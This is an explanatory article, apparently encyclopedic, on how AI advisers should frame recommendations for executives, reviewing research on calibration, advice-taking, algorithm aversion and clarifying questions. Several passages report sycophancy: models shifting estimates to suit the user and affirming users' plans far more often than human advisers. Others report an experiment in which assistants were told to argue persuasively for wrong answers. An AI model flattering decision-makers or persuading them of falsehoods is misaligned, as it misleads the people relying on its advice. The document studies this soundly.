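# How an AI adviser should present recommendations on consequential organizational decisions

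## What an AI adviser to an organization has to get right

An AI adviser is an AI model that recommends a course of action to a decision-maker. In organizations, the decision-maker is usually an executive or a board deciding, for example, whether to enter a market, buy a company or close a site. The adviser is now typically a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which reads documents and answers in ordinary prose. Much of the research on how such a model should answer is older than the models. Psychologists have studied how people use advice since at least the 1990s, and later researchers studied when people distrust algorithms and when they accept a machine's output without checking it. The measure of good advice throughout is the quality of the resulting decision.

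Suppose the chief executive of a dental equipment maker is considering buying one of its distributors, in Poland, for €40 million. She gives an AI model three years of the distributor's accounts, a consultant's market study and a draft of the board paper. She says she is inclined to go ahead and asks whether she should. According to the accounts, two hospital groups provide more than half of the distributor's sales. Nothing in the file shows when their contracts end.

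An overconfident model recommends that she buy because the deal will pay for itself in four years. That figure holds only if both hospital groups stay, but the model does not mention them. A model that hedges lists some strategic benefits and integration risks, notes that much will depend on execution, and suggests that she consult her professional advisers. All of this is true, but it would be true of any acquisition. A model that echoes her view praises the strategic fit and expands on the reasons she has already given. If she had leaned against buying, it would have found reasons for caution in the same file. Its recommendation might be right, but she cannot tell, because it adds nothing to what she put in.

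A more useful answer would advise her to go ahead only if both contracts have at least two years left. It would give rough odds of the four-year payback and leave the choice to her.

### Decisiveness, calibrated uncertainty and deference

Each of the poor replies fails to meet a different demand. Decisiveness means committing to an option, or at least naming the fact the choice depends on. Calibrated uncertainty means stating as much confidence as the evidence supports and no more. Deference means leaving the choice to the person or board entitled to make it and answerable for the result. An adviser can defer and still tell the decision-maker plainly that the choice is a mistake.

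Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims made with that confidence prove true. If an adviser says "70% likely" about a hundred different things, about seventy of them should happen. It follows that nobody can check calibration on a single deal: a 70% forecast that fails is no evidence of a bad forecaster, or very little. Calibration is also not enough by itself. If 40% of acquisitions of some type succeed, an adviser who answers "40%" to every executive who asks about one is perfectly calibrated and cannot help any of them tell a good target from a bad one. (Scoring rules, which grade stated probabilities against what happened, penalize both faults.)

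An adviser can be confident that an option is the best available without being confident that it will succeed. Separating the two removes part of the conflict between decisiveness and calibrated uncertainty. Suppose a company is considering a purchase that has a 55% chance of working, and it would gain as much from success as it would lose from failure. Leaving aside how much risk the company can bear, buying is better than doing nothing. The adviser can recommend the purchase firmly, and should add that failure is nearly as likely as success.

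The rest of the conflict comes from how people interpret answers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that users mistake stylistic polish for reliability, and that current models default to confident, fluent answers and cannot reliably express uncertainty. A plain "buy" may therefore convey more certainty than the model has grounds for. But if the model adds qualifications until no reader could overestimate its certainty, it ends up with the hedged reply.

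Deference conflicts with decisiveness in a similar way. The decision formally stays with the executive, but a firm verdict from a fluent source may settle it in practice. An adviser might blur its verdict to leave her more room, but then she doesn't get the clear assessment she asked for. It seems better to defer to her on the choice but not on the assessment. She is entitled to buy the distributor, but her wanting to buy it does not change the odds. A model that shifts its estimate of the odds to suit her is being sycophantic, which means pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

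The adviser's task is harder when the chief executive knows things that are not in the file. For example, the purchasing director of one hospital group may have told her last week that the group plans to renew. If she objects to the adviser's caution, a calibrated adviser should change its assessment if her objection is evidence, but not if it is only a preference. The adviser often cannot tell which it is from the wording of the objection alone, so it has to ask.

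### Which decisions count as consequential

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) defines strategic decisions as commitments of resources and courses of action that shape long-term performance. It draws on decades of management research to explain why these decisions are hard. Their parts depend on one another, and the stakes are high. The commitments run over several periods, and the company can only partly undo them. Feedback is late and noisy, and the company lacks clear precedents or rules.

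It also matters to an adviser that the people who bear the result of a decision are often not the people who make it. When a company closes a site, the employees, the suppliers and the town all bear some of the harm, and none of them is in the conversation with the model. A consequential organizational decision is therefore one with high stakes, partly irreversible commitments, several affected parties, slow and noisy feedback, and few precedents. A decision can qualify without having all of these features to a high degree. Site closures, for example, have plenty of precedents but are still very hard to reverse.

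A bank that approves thousands of small loans a year learns within months or a few years which borrowers defaulted, and it can correct whatever system advised it. As Allen and McDonald point out, earlier AI systems did well on some high-stakes tasks of this sort, such as radiology and quantitative trading, but they learned from well-structured, repeatable data, which strategic decisions rarely if ever supply. Language models made AI advice on strategy plausible because they can work from unstructured text such as board papers and market studies, but they did not solve the lack of feedback. A company that buys one distributor every five years will never collect enough outcomes to discover that events its adviser calls 70% likely happen only 50% of the time. Anyone who wants to know how reliable the adviser's estimates are has to find out from other evidence before the advice is needed.

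### How much executives use AI

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In a typical working week, 28% did not use AI, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours, and 7% for more than five. The average was roughly 1.5 hours, which the team estimated by assigning a number of hours to each band. Chief executives used AI more than finance chiefs did.

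Companies with something to sell report much higher AI use. *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), from the software company SAP, reports that 48% of the 300 top executives it surveyed at large American firms used generative AI daily. *AI at Work* (2026), from the consultancy BCG, reports that 93% of leaders use AI daily or several times a week. *Quick Thinking 2.0*, from Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, reports that 62% of 200 British business leaders use AI "to make their decisions". Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* makes the much stronger claim that the same 62% use it for the majority of their decisions.

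Commercial interest does not fully explain the difference. A university survey of senior leaders at large American companies, which Knowledge at Wharton summarized in 2025, also found high use: 46% daily and 82% weekly. Firm size explains part of the difference, since Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at larger firms and SAP polled only companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Recruitment also matters. The central banks and universities behind *Firm Data on AI* do not pay respondents, and in the American and British panels they recruit by telephone to confirm each person's position. Paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, and *Firm Data on AI* cites an estimate that they make up as much as 80% of respondents.

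The remaining difference between the surveys comes from their units. An executive who consults a chatbot for ten minutes every working day is a daily user in SAP's terms and falls into the "up to an hour" band in *Firm Data on AI*. The academic surveys report similar rates of weekly use, at 72% and 82%. It seems doubtful that executives rely on AI for most of their decisions, because an hour and a half a week leaves little time for that.

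These figures are also about a year old, and use was rising fast. In Britain, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year, while the share of executives who did not use AI fell from 45% to 25%. Yotzov and colleagues planned another round for May to July 2026, with four more countries.

None of these numbers measures how many consequential decisions involve AI advice. The question in *Firm Data on AI* covers any personal use at work, so an executive who uses AI to tidy up emails counts the same as one who asks it about an acquisition. Surveys of attitudes don't measure this either. In *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, Peck (2026) reports that about a third of executives trust AI above their own judgement, but notes that the survey did not measure whether they follow its advice.

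### Measuring what people do with advice

Researchers mostly study how people use advice through the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate or a choice, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) traces the design to Harvey and Fischer (1997), Yaniv (2004), and Bonaccio and Dalal (2006). The advisers in the early studies were people, but the design is easy to apply to AI advisers. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) says that the adviser only advises and the judge is responsible for the final decision, and an AI model and an executive have the same roles.

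When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a sales director expects a new product to sell 40,000 units in its first year, the adviser says 60,000, and the director settles on 46,000. The weight of advice, calculated in thousands of units, is (46 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 6/20 = 0.30, so the director moved 30% of the way from the first estimate to the advice. A weight of 0 means the director ignored the advice, 1 means the director adopted it, and 0.5 means the director split the difference. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It is negative if the director moves away from the advice and above 1 if the director overshoots it.

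It also needs an answer on a scale, which "should we buy this company?" does not have. For yes-or-no questions, researchers count how often people switch answers. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed participants the advice only when it contradicted their first choice, because in a trial run with ten students nobody changed an answer that the advice had confirmed. That is reasonable for counting switches, but it misses changes in confidence. An executive who goes from 55% to 90% sure after seeing that the model's advice matches her view has not switched, but she may well cancel the last round of checks. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a design that can detect such a change, in which participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, both before and after they saw the AI's prediction and its explanation.

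Real decisions are more complicated than either version. Executives often ask the model before they have formed a view, so there is no first estimate to compare with. They also listen to bankers, colleagues and board members, so the model is only one influence among several.

The larger limitation is that the weight of advice measures how far someone moved, not whether the move was wise. The director's weight is 0.30 however many units the product sells. If it sells 58,000, the director should have moved much further, because the final estimate misses by 12,000 and the advice by only 2,000. If it sells 35,000, the director should not have moved at all, because the first estimate misses by only 5,000 and the final one by 11,000.

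Researchers therefore distinguish good and bad uses of advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. Underreliance is rejecting or discounting advice that would have improved the decision. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it improves the decision and rejecting it when it does not. All three terms describe behaviour, and Ibrahim and colleagues stress that this differs from trust, which is a state of mind. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whether or not they trust it.

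It is hard to say when advice on a consequential decision was wrong. The test is whether the advice was right given what the adviser and the executive could have known at the time, and people will disagree about that. A bad outcome alone doesn't show that the advice was wrong, since sound advice to take a 70% chance will be followed by failure three times in ten. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related point about life choices and ethical judgements, where overreliance is harder to detect because there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer.

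### Why acceptance and satisfaction are poor measures

Acceptance is much easier to count, and a company that sells or deploys an AI adviser will be tempted to count it. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) offers a cleaner way to think about it. The paper scores an adviser by the expected loss of the final decision, after the human has accepted or rejected the advice, and treats acceptance as a separate step on the way there. In the simplest case, let *p* be the chance that the decision-maker accepts. Then

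expected loss = *p* × (loss if she follows the advice) + (1 − *p*) × (loss if she follows her own judgement)

If following the advice leads to a loss of 10 and following her own judgement leads to a loss of 30, raising *p*, the probability that she accepts the advice, from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the expected loss from 20 to 12. If the two losses are swapped, the same change raises the expected loss from 20 to 28. Greater acceptance therefore helps only when the advice is better than what she would have done alone, and the acceptance rate doesn't show whether it is. The goal is a high *p* in the first kind of case and a low *p* in the second. *The Value of AI Advice* also lets the adviser make no recommendation, which leaves her first judgement standing. An adviser graded on acceptance would get no credit for that, even when it was the best choice.

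Satisfaction is a worse measure, because it rewards an AI for agreeing with whatever an executive proposes. The technology news site DIGIT reported that 83% of executives in Confluent's survey felt "less stressed when AI backs them up". But an executive will feel much the same relief whether the model has examined her plan and found it sound or has simply agreed with her. The chief executive with the Polish distributor would probably have given a high rating to an AI that simply agreed with her, and she would have gone to her board without knowing when the two hospital contracts end.

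## How decision-makers weigh advice from people and from machines

People usually give an adviser's opinion less weight than their own, even when the adviser knows as much as they do. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting. When Bonaccio and Dalal reviewed the field in 2006, researchers had proposed many influences on this discounting, from the decision-maker's confidence to the kind of task, but had too few studies of each to pool. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 346 results from 17,296 participants and found an average weight of advice of 0.39. The true average may be lower, because tests for publication bias suggested that some studies with low weights were missing, and because researchers usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which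 raises the average.

Whether 0.39 is too low depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose the judge and the adviser make independent errors, and neither leans consistently high or low. If the judge's errors have variance *J* and the adviser's have variance *A*, a judge who gives the advice weight *w* ends up with

expected squared error = (1 − *w*)² × *J* + *w*² × *A*

This is smallest when *w* = *J* / (*J* + *A*). For an adviser exactly as good as the judge, the best weight is 0.5, which halves the judge's squared error. A weight of 0.39 cuts it to 52% of its original value, so discounting the advice adds almost no error. But if the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, *A* is a quarter of *J* and the best weight is 0.8, which cuts the squared error to 20%. A weight of 0.39 leaves 41%, about twice as much.

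People give better advisers more weight, but not nearly enough. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial agents in turn. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.36. When the agent was more accurate than they were, participants improved by 16 percentage points but still finished 6 points below the agent, so they would have done better to copy its answers. The best possible use of the same information would have added another 12 points. The errors persisted in a second experiment, in which participants saw their own accuracy and the agent's before they started.

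An average can also hide what individuals do. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning from the psychologists Soll and Larrick that participants may not be averaging at all. If six people in ten ignored the advice and the other four adopted it completely, the average weight on the advice would be 0.40, even though nobody had moved 40% of the way toward it.

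### Why people discount advice

There are several explanations for why people discount advice, and more than one could be right. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* is usually cited for the idea that people can inspect their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes anchoring, in which people start from their first estimate and adjust too little. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* argues that people discount advice because they are highly confident in their first decision and have little trust in the advice. Ignorance of the adviser's quality can't be the whole explanation, because Zonca and colleagues' participants discounted advisers whose accuracy they had just read about.

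Discounting advice may also be sensible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but points out that outside the experiments too much trust can do serious harm. An executive has good reason to discount advice from an investment bank whose fee depends on the deal. The argument is weaker for an adviser with no stake in the outcome and a record that anyone can look up.

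Of the factors Bailey and colleagues could test, people's beliefs about an adviser's quality had the largest effect on how far they followed the advice. Participants moved 48% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested high quality, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested poor quality. The team could grade the actual accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the results and left it out of the main analysis, so we can't learn much from the meta-analysis about how well people recognize good advice.

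People also follow advice more closely on subjective or uncertain questions than on questions with one correct answer, at least when they know nothing particular about the adviser. Participants moved 55% of the way toward the advice on uncertain questions, such as forecasts of share prices, compared with 35% on factual ones, such as the distance between two cities. Whether to enter a market is more like a forecast, so an executive asking that question may discount advice less than the overall average suggests. However, nearly all of these experiments involved anonymous advisers and numerical answers.

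### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known lines of research on advice from algorithms seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which participants saw forecasts being made by an algorithm, a person, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

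The same team found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants choosing between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm were far more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. How much they could adjust made little difference, which suggests that having some control mattered more to them than having a lot. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a small average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting, such as presenting the task as more objective or telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful, had the largest effect, at 0.55. Such changes improve decisions only if the algorithm is better than the person, and they would presumably increase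 the use of a bad algorithm too.

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite of aversion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated quantities from a picture or forecast things like the popularity of songs, then received advice labeled as coming from an algorithm or from people. They gave more weight to the advice when it was labeled as the algorithm's. The effect shrank when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also smaller among people who made forecasts for a living, who relied less on the algorithm than lay people did and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

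These results conflict less than the two names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no record of the algorithm's performance. Someone can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and her own judgement to both. The chief executive considering the Polish distributor already has a view of the deal and years of experience in the industry, so she resembles Logg and colleagues' professionals more than their lay participants.

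*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general account. It proposes that people prefer AI to humans only when they see the AI as more capable and think the decision does not call for personal treatment, and that otherwise they prefer humans. The team tested this on 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. Elsewhere, they preferred humans by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, a moderate effect. For example, MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for fraud detection, but for therapy and job interviews they want someone who will see them as individuals.

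Results vary widely around these averages. Qin and colleagues' supplement repeats the analysis, splitting the studies at the median scores for capability and personalization. The average in the favourable group falls to 0.20, and four out of five new studies in that group would be expected to fall between −0.26 and 0.66. A new study could therefore easily find aversion even when both conditions hold. The supplement's list of included studies also stops at 2022, before most people had used anything like ChatGPT.

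It is unclear where strategic decisions fall in this scheme. An acquisition is not personal in the way that therapy is, but executives may well think that a model trained on other companies' data will miss what is distinctive about theirs. If so, they would discount its advice for much the same reason as a patient who wants a human doctor. None of these sources tests this possibility on executives.

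Attitudes have also changed. Zehnle and colleagues (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades of experiments on consumers. The average preference was −0.21, again in favour of humans, but it had come close to zero in the most recent years. The change was clearest in judgements about performance and competence. Responses were less negative in business and management than in areas such as transport and public safety, and the effects shrank as the experiments became more realistic. An adviser built on the assumption that executives distrust machines would therefore be working from old evidence. (The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, and Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. It is probably best not to rely on either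 for fine distinctions.)

### What people learn from a language model's record

In most experiments so far, the advice was a number or a short statement. A language model also gives its reasons and answers objections. If people discount advice because they can't see the adviser's reasons, they should discount a language model's advice less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the model's reasons are bad.

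Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had secretly told the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth question measured how much participants now relied on it. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

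The assistant had its hardest task in the third experiment, which had 420 students. The final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of participants who adopted the assistant's answer to the final question in each of the first three experiments.

| | Assistant right on the first four questions | Assistant wrong on the first four questions |
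|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, participant unsure | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, participant confident and correct | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, participant confident and correct | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, it made no detectable difference to the assistant's persuasiveness whether it had been right or wrong all four times (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). With feedback, people told the two apart, although in the first experiment 61% still followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times in a row.

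The 67% are participants who gave up a right answer they were almost certain of because an assistant that had always been right argued against it. Appropriate reliance would have meant rejecting the advice on that question, however good the assistant's record. Without feedback, the same record persuaded only 38%. So feedback taught people which assistant was reliable overall, but it also made them more likely to follow that assistant when it was wrong.

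Giving reasons made advice more persuasive. In the same experiment, 42% of participants who had a conversation with the assistant adopted its answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message naming the "correct" answer. The answer was always wrong, so the extra persuasion only did harm. In the first two experiments, participants felt very sure of their answers to the opening questions. When the assistant disagreed with them on the first question, it changed their minds 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the final question, where they were unsure, the assistant was no more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. People seem able to detect some bad arguments on subjects they know, but those are not usually the subjects on which they need advice.

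The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, and everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser backed the participant's first answer, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65%. In the first conversation, before any adviser had a record, AI advisers that disagreed with the participant already persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. A perfect record then helped the AI but not the humans. On the final question, AI advisers with a perfect record persuaded participants 90% of the time and those with a mixed record 55%, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers.

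Reliance on the AI thus started high and fell when people saw it make mistakes. Yaniv and Kleinberger had already found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. An AI adviser appears to start with a good reputation, which only visible mistakes damage.

These numbers probably overstate the influence of an ordinary AI adviser. The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make false claims, most of the participants were students, and the questions were puzzles with no consequences. Other factors could have made the numbers too low. The models were GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which newer ones have since overtaken, and participants had read a warning that the adviser might be wrong.

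### When feedback takes years

Like participants in the no-feedback condition, executives making consequential decisions mostly can't tell whether the advice they received was good, and the outcomes they do see can mislead them. Jones and colleagues note that business outcomes depend on many factors, so a failure may not be due to the assistant. An acquisition can fail because of a recession, a manager's departure or a badly handled payroll merger. If the company turns the deal down, it may never learn what would have happened.

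Even if the result of each decision were clear, results would arrive too slowly to show which adviser is better. If one adviser's recommended acquisitions succeed 70% of the time and another's succeed 50% of the time, the worse adviser still has about a 40% chance of doing at least as well as the better one over four deals. A company that buys a distributor every five years would take twenty years to make that many deals. Four questions were enough in the experiments only because the assistants were always right or always wrong, and because every question had a definite answer that the participant saw within minutes.

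An executive may therefore go on trusting a poor adviser for as long as she uses it. She will probably feel she knows how good it is, because she has used it for hundreds of smaller tasks where she could see the result, such as summaries and spreadsheet formulas. Those tasks gave her real feedback, but on a different skill. A model that has never got a formula wrong can still be badly wrong about whether two hospital groups will renew their contracts. The 67% shows how a good record can lead people to trust an answer they shouldn't.

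### Preferring the advice without following it

People can also think highly of AI advice without changing what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, offered participants a lottery prize of £97, which they could keep or share with a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser much higher than the human one, by about 0.9 standard deviations on trustworthiness, how convincing the advice was and its quality. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant.

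These results do not show that AI advice has no effect. The evidence for no difference was weak to moderate and, more importantly, the human and AI advisers recommended nearly the same thing. Those that named a sum suggested about £36 on average, whether they were human or AI. The AI also affirmed what the participant was already doing in 87% of conversations, against 47% for the humans, and it never challenged anyone outright. An adviser that agrees with people gives them little reason to change their minds. Jones and colleagues found large effects with an assistant that was instructed to disagree. This difference, and the fact that a donation has no correct answer, seem the most likely reasons that the two studies' results differed so much.

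Maier and colleagues also put the donation decision directly to the model, outside any conversation, and it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it accommodated the user and suggested far less. An executive who tells the model what she plans to do may likewise get a different recommendation than if she had only described the options.

### What rank does to advice-taking

Research on power suggests that executives are likely to be especially hard to advise. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) found that people with more power took less advice, partly because they were more confident. The pattern held in a survey of working professionals, whose co-workers rated how much advice they took, and in experiments that made some participants feel powerful. In one experiment, the powerful participants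 were also less accurate. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) found that most people gave experts more weight than novices, but that people who felt powerful discounted both. The researchers attributed this to confidence and to feeling competitive with the expert.

Surveys about AI suggest the opposite. In August 2026, the research company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work. According to Peck, 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of staff who manage nobody. The sample included 503 executives, so their figure has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, and the gap between executives and managers could be chance. The clear difference is between people who manage others and people who don't. Charter also counted vice presidents,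 owners and founders as executives, so probably few of the 503 run an organization as large as a listed company.

The two findings may differ because the power experiments used human advisers. If powerful people discount experts partly because they feel in competition with them, a chatbot may not provoke the same reaction, but this is a guess that none of these studies tested. Executives may also ask different questions. Brian Elliott, who co-led the Charter survey, told Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, that AI is good at the summaries and high-level answers that leaders need, while other workers deal with specifics, where its gaps show. If so, executives may trust AI more because they see fewer of its mistakes, which would fit Jones and colleagues' results on feedback. The survey also covered only people who already use AI at work, so it left out sceptics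 who don't.

Other surveys are less consistent. CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI* reports a survey in which 72% of workers said they would follow a co-worker over AI if the two disagreed. Futurism describes a survey of 200 business leaders, apparently the Confluent one, in which 140 said they had second-guessed their own ideas when AI disagreed. Respondents are agreeing to different things when the wording changes from "trust" to "follow" or "second-guess". An executive, for example, can second-guess an idea and still go ahead with it.

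This probably shouldn't count much against the experiments, because what people say about advice is a poor guide to what they do with it. Maier and colleagues' participants rated the AI far above the human adviser but gave about the same amount with either. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, participants who had received only wrong advice, and no feedback, rated the assistant as wrong more often than those who had received only right advice, but followed it just as much. Qin and colleagues also found more appreciation of AI in attitudes than in behaviour. Executives' own answers are inconsistent too. According to Batchelder, 81% told Charter they always or usually fact-check AI output, compared with 71% of workers, yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubted. Elliott attributes this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake.

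Few studies have observed real executives taking or rejecting advice on decisions like their own, which would be the best evidence, although one experiment had managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price after consulting either ChatGPT or their peers. The power experiments measured behaviour, but with human advisers, and the Charter survey on AI measured only stated trust. Neither shows whether a chief executive will give a model's advice on an acquisition too much or too little weight.

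### What an adviser can infer about the person it is advising

An adviser should infer very little from who the decision-maker is. Bailey and colleagues found no effect of age or gender on how much weight people give advice, and the evidence on rank is conflicting. The adviser therefore cannot tell from a job title whether someone will ignore its recommendations or adopt all of them. Praise is also an unreliable sign, because a chief executive who says she trusts the model completely may still do what she had already planned.

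The conversation itself contains better evidence. In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who started out more confident were harder to persuade, so it helps the adviser to know what she thought before she asked, and how sure she was. But many of the answers that participants felt surest about were wrong, so the adviser learns more by asking what her view is based on. If she has spoken to the purchasing director at one of the hospital groups, she can check the adviser's reasoning about that contract. If her view comes from the same consultant's report that the adviser has read, she is poorly placed to catch the report's mistakes. In either case, the adviser shouldn't assume that she has learned from past decisions how much to trust it.

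An adviser should give the probability it has good grounds for, without exaggerating to offset the discounting it expects. Suppose the chief executive puts the chance that the distributor will pay for itself in four years at 80%, and the adviser has good grounds for 60%. If she moves 39% of the way towards any number she hears, the adviser would have to say 29% to bring her down to 60%. But she may be one of the people who adopt advice whole, and the adviser cannot tell in advance. If she believed the 29%, and the deal would gain as much by succeeding as it would lose by failing, she would turn down a purchase worth making.

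## Settling the question before recommending

In the Polish distributor example, the adviser's 60% is the chance that the purchase pays for itself in four years. That number is useful only if a four-year payback is what the company wants from the deal. If the chief executive cares more about keeping a competitor out of Poland, she might reasonably buy at much worse odds. She can waive the four-year test if it came from a consultant's template, but not if the board set it.

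The adviser needs to examine the options just as carefully. The question "Should we buy?" suggests only two, but the company might also renew its distribution agreement, take a minority stake or open its own sales office. Some of these may be unavailable, for example if the owners will only sell the whole business. The adviser also needs to know the constraints (such as a borrowing limit), the deadline, what the company could undo later, and who else the decision affects. A second distributor with exclusive rights in part of Poland, for instance, might be able to block the deal.

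Much of this will already be in the file, and an executive who has to fill in a long questionnaire before getting advice will probably stop asking for it. The adviser therefore needs a rule for deciding what to ask.

### When to ask and when to assume

A workable rule is to ask when a plausible answer would change the recommendation, and otherwise to state the assumption and go on. The idea comes from decision theory, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models:

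value of a question = (expected value of the best choice after hearing the answer) − (expected value of the best choice now)

The adviser should ask if this value exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose the purchase gains €10 million if both hospital contracts have at least two years left and loses €12 million otherwise, and the adviser puts the chance of the good case at 60%. Buying without checking the contracts is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = €1.2 million on average, which is better than doing nothing. If the chief executive checks first, she buys only in the good case, which raises the average to 0.6 × 10 = €6 million. Checking is therefore worth €4.8 million, and it may take only an email. If she could get out of a bad purchase for €2 million, checking would be worth only €0.8 million, so the adviser needs to know what the company can undo.

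Two questions about her request pass this test:

- When do the hospital contracts end, and can the hospitals leave if the distributor changes hands?
- What happens if the company doesn't buy? If a competitor would buy the distributor instead, the purchase might be worth making even at poor odds of payback.

Two others fail it:

- When does the contract with a dental chain that provides 3% of sales end? This sounds just like the hospital question, but losing 3% of sales would not turn a good purchase into a bad one.
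- Will integration cost €1 million or €2 million? The recommendation is the same either way, so the adviser can assume €1.5 million, say so, and let her correct it.

*SpecEval* (2025) reproduces similar rules that OpenAI wrote for its own models. A model should replace trivial questions with assumptions that the user can correct, and should usually attempt an answer unless a wrong assumption would be too harmful. A wrong assumption about an acquisition often would be that harmful.

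People seem to follow roughly the same logic. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave participants ambiguous instructions, for example to fetch a pot from one of several cabinets or break down one of several doors. Participants were more inclined to ask for clarification when they were unsure and when a mistake would have serious consequences, though the stakes had a smaller effect than the uncertainty. An adviser on acquisitions should probably give the stakes more weight than these participants did.

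The person also has to be able to answer the question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists this as a condition for a useful question, along with two others: the model can't find the answer itself, and it has enough knowledge to use the answer. The chief executive can look up when a contract ends, but not whether the hospital will renew it. When nobody has the answer yet, a pilot can sometimes provide it.

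### Whether models ask the right questions

Models often notice that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognized most of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity. But when they were simply asked the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Models asked for clarification even less often when they also received relevant documents, which suggests that an executive who uploads long documents may get fewer questions back. The models were old, though, with GPT-4.1 among the newest.

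Newer models ask more questions, but they are not much better at choosing which ones to ask. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) tested four models on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. A simulated operator, modelled on 79 sessions with people, held facts that the model needed. Software calculated which facts would change the best plan, and the researchers paired many of these with similar facts that would not. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline affected the best plan, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline did not.

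The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, produced an unworkable first plan on 58% of tasks. It averaged 0.60 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (unworkable), compared with 0.03 when it had all the facts from the start. On one set of larger problems, it asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

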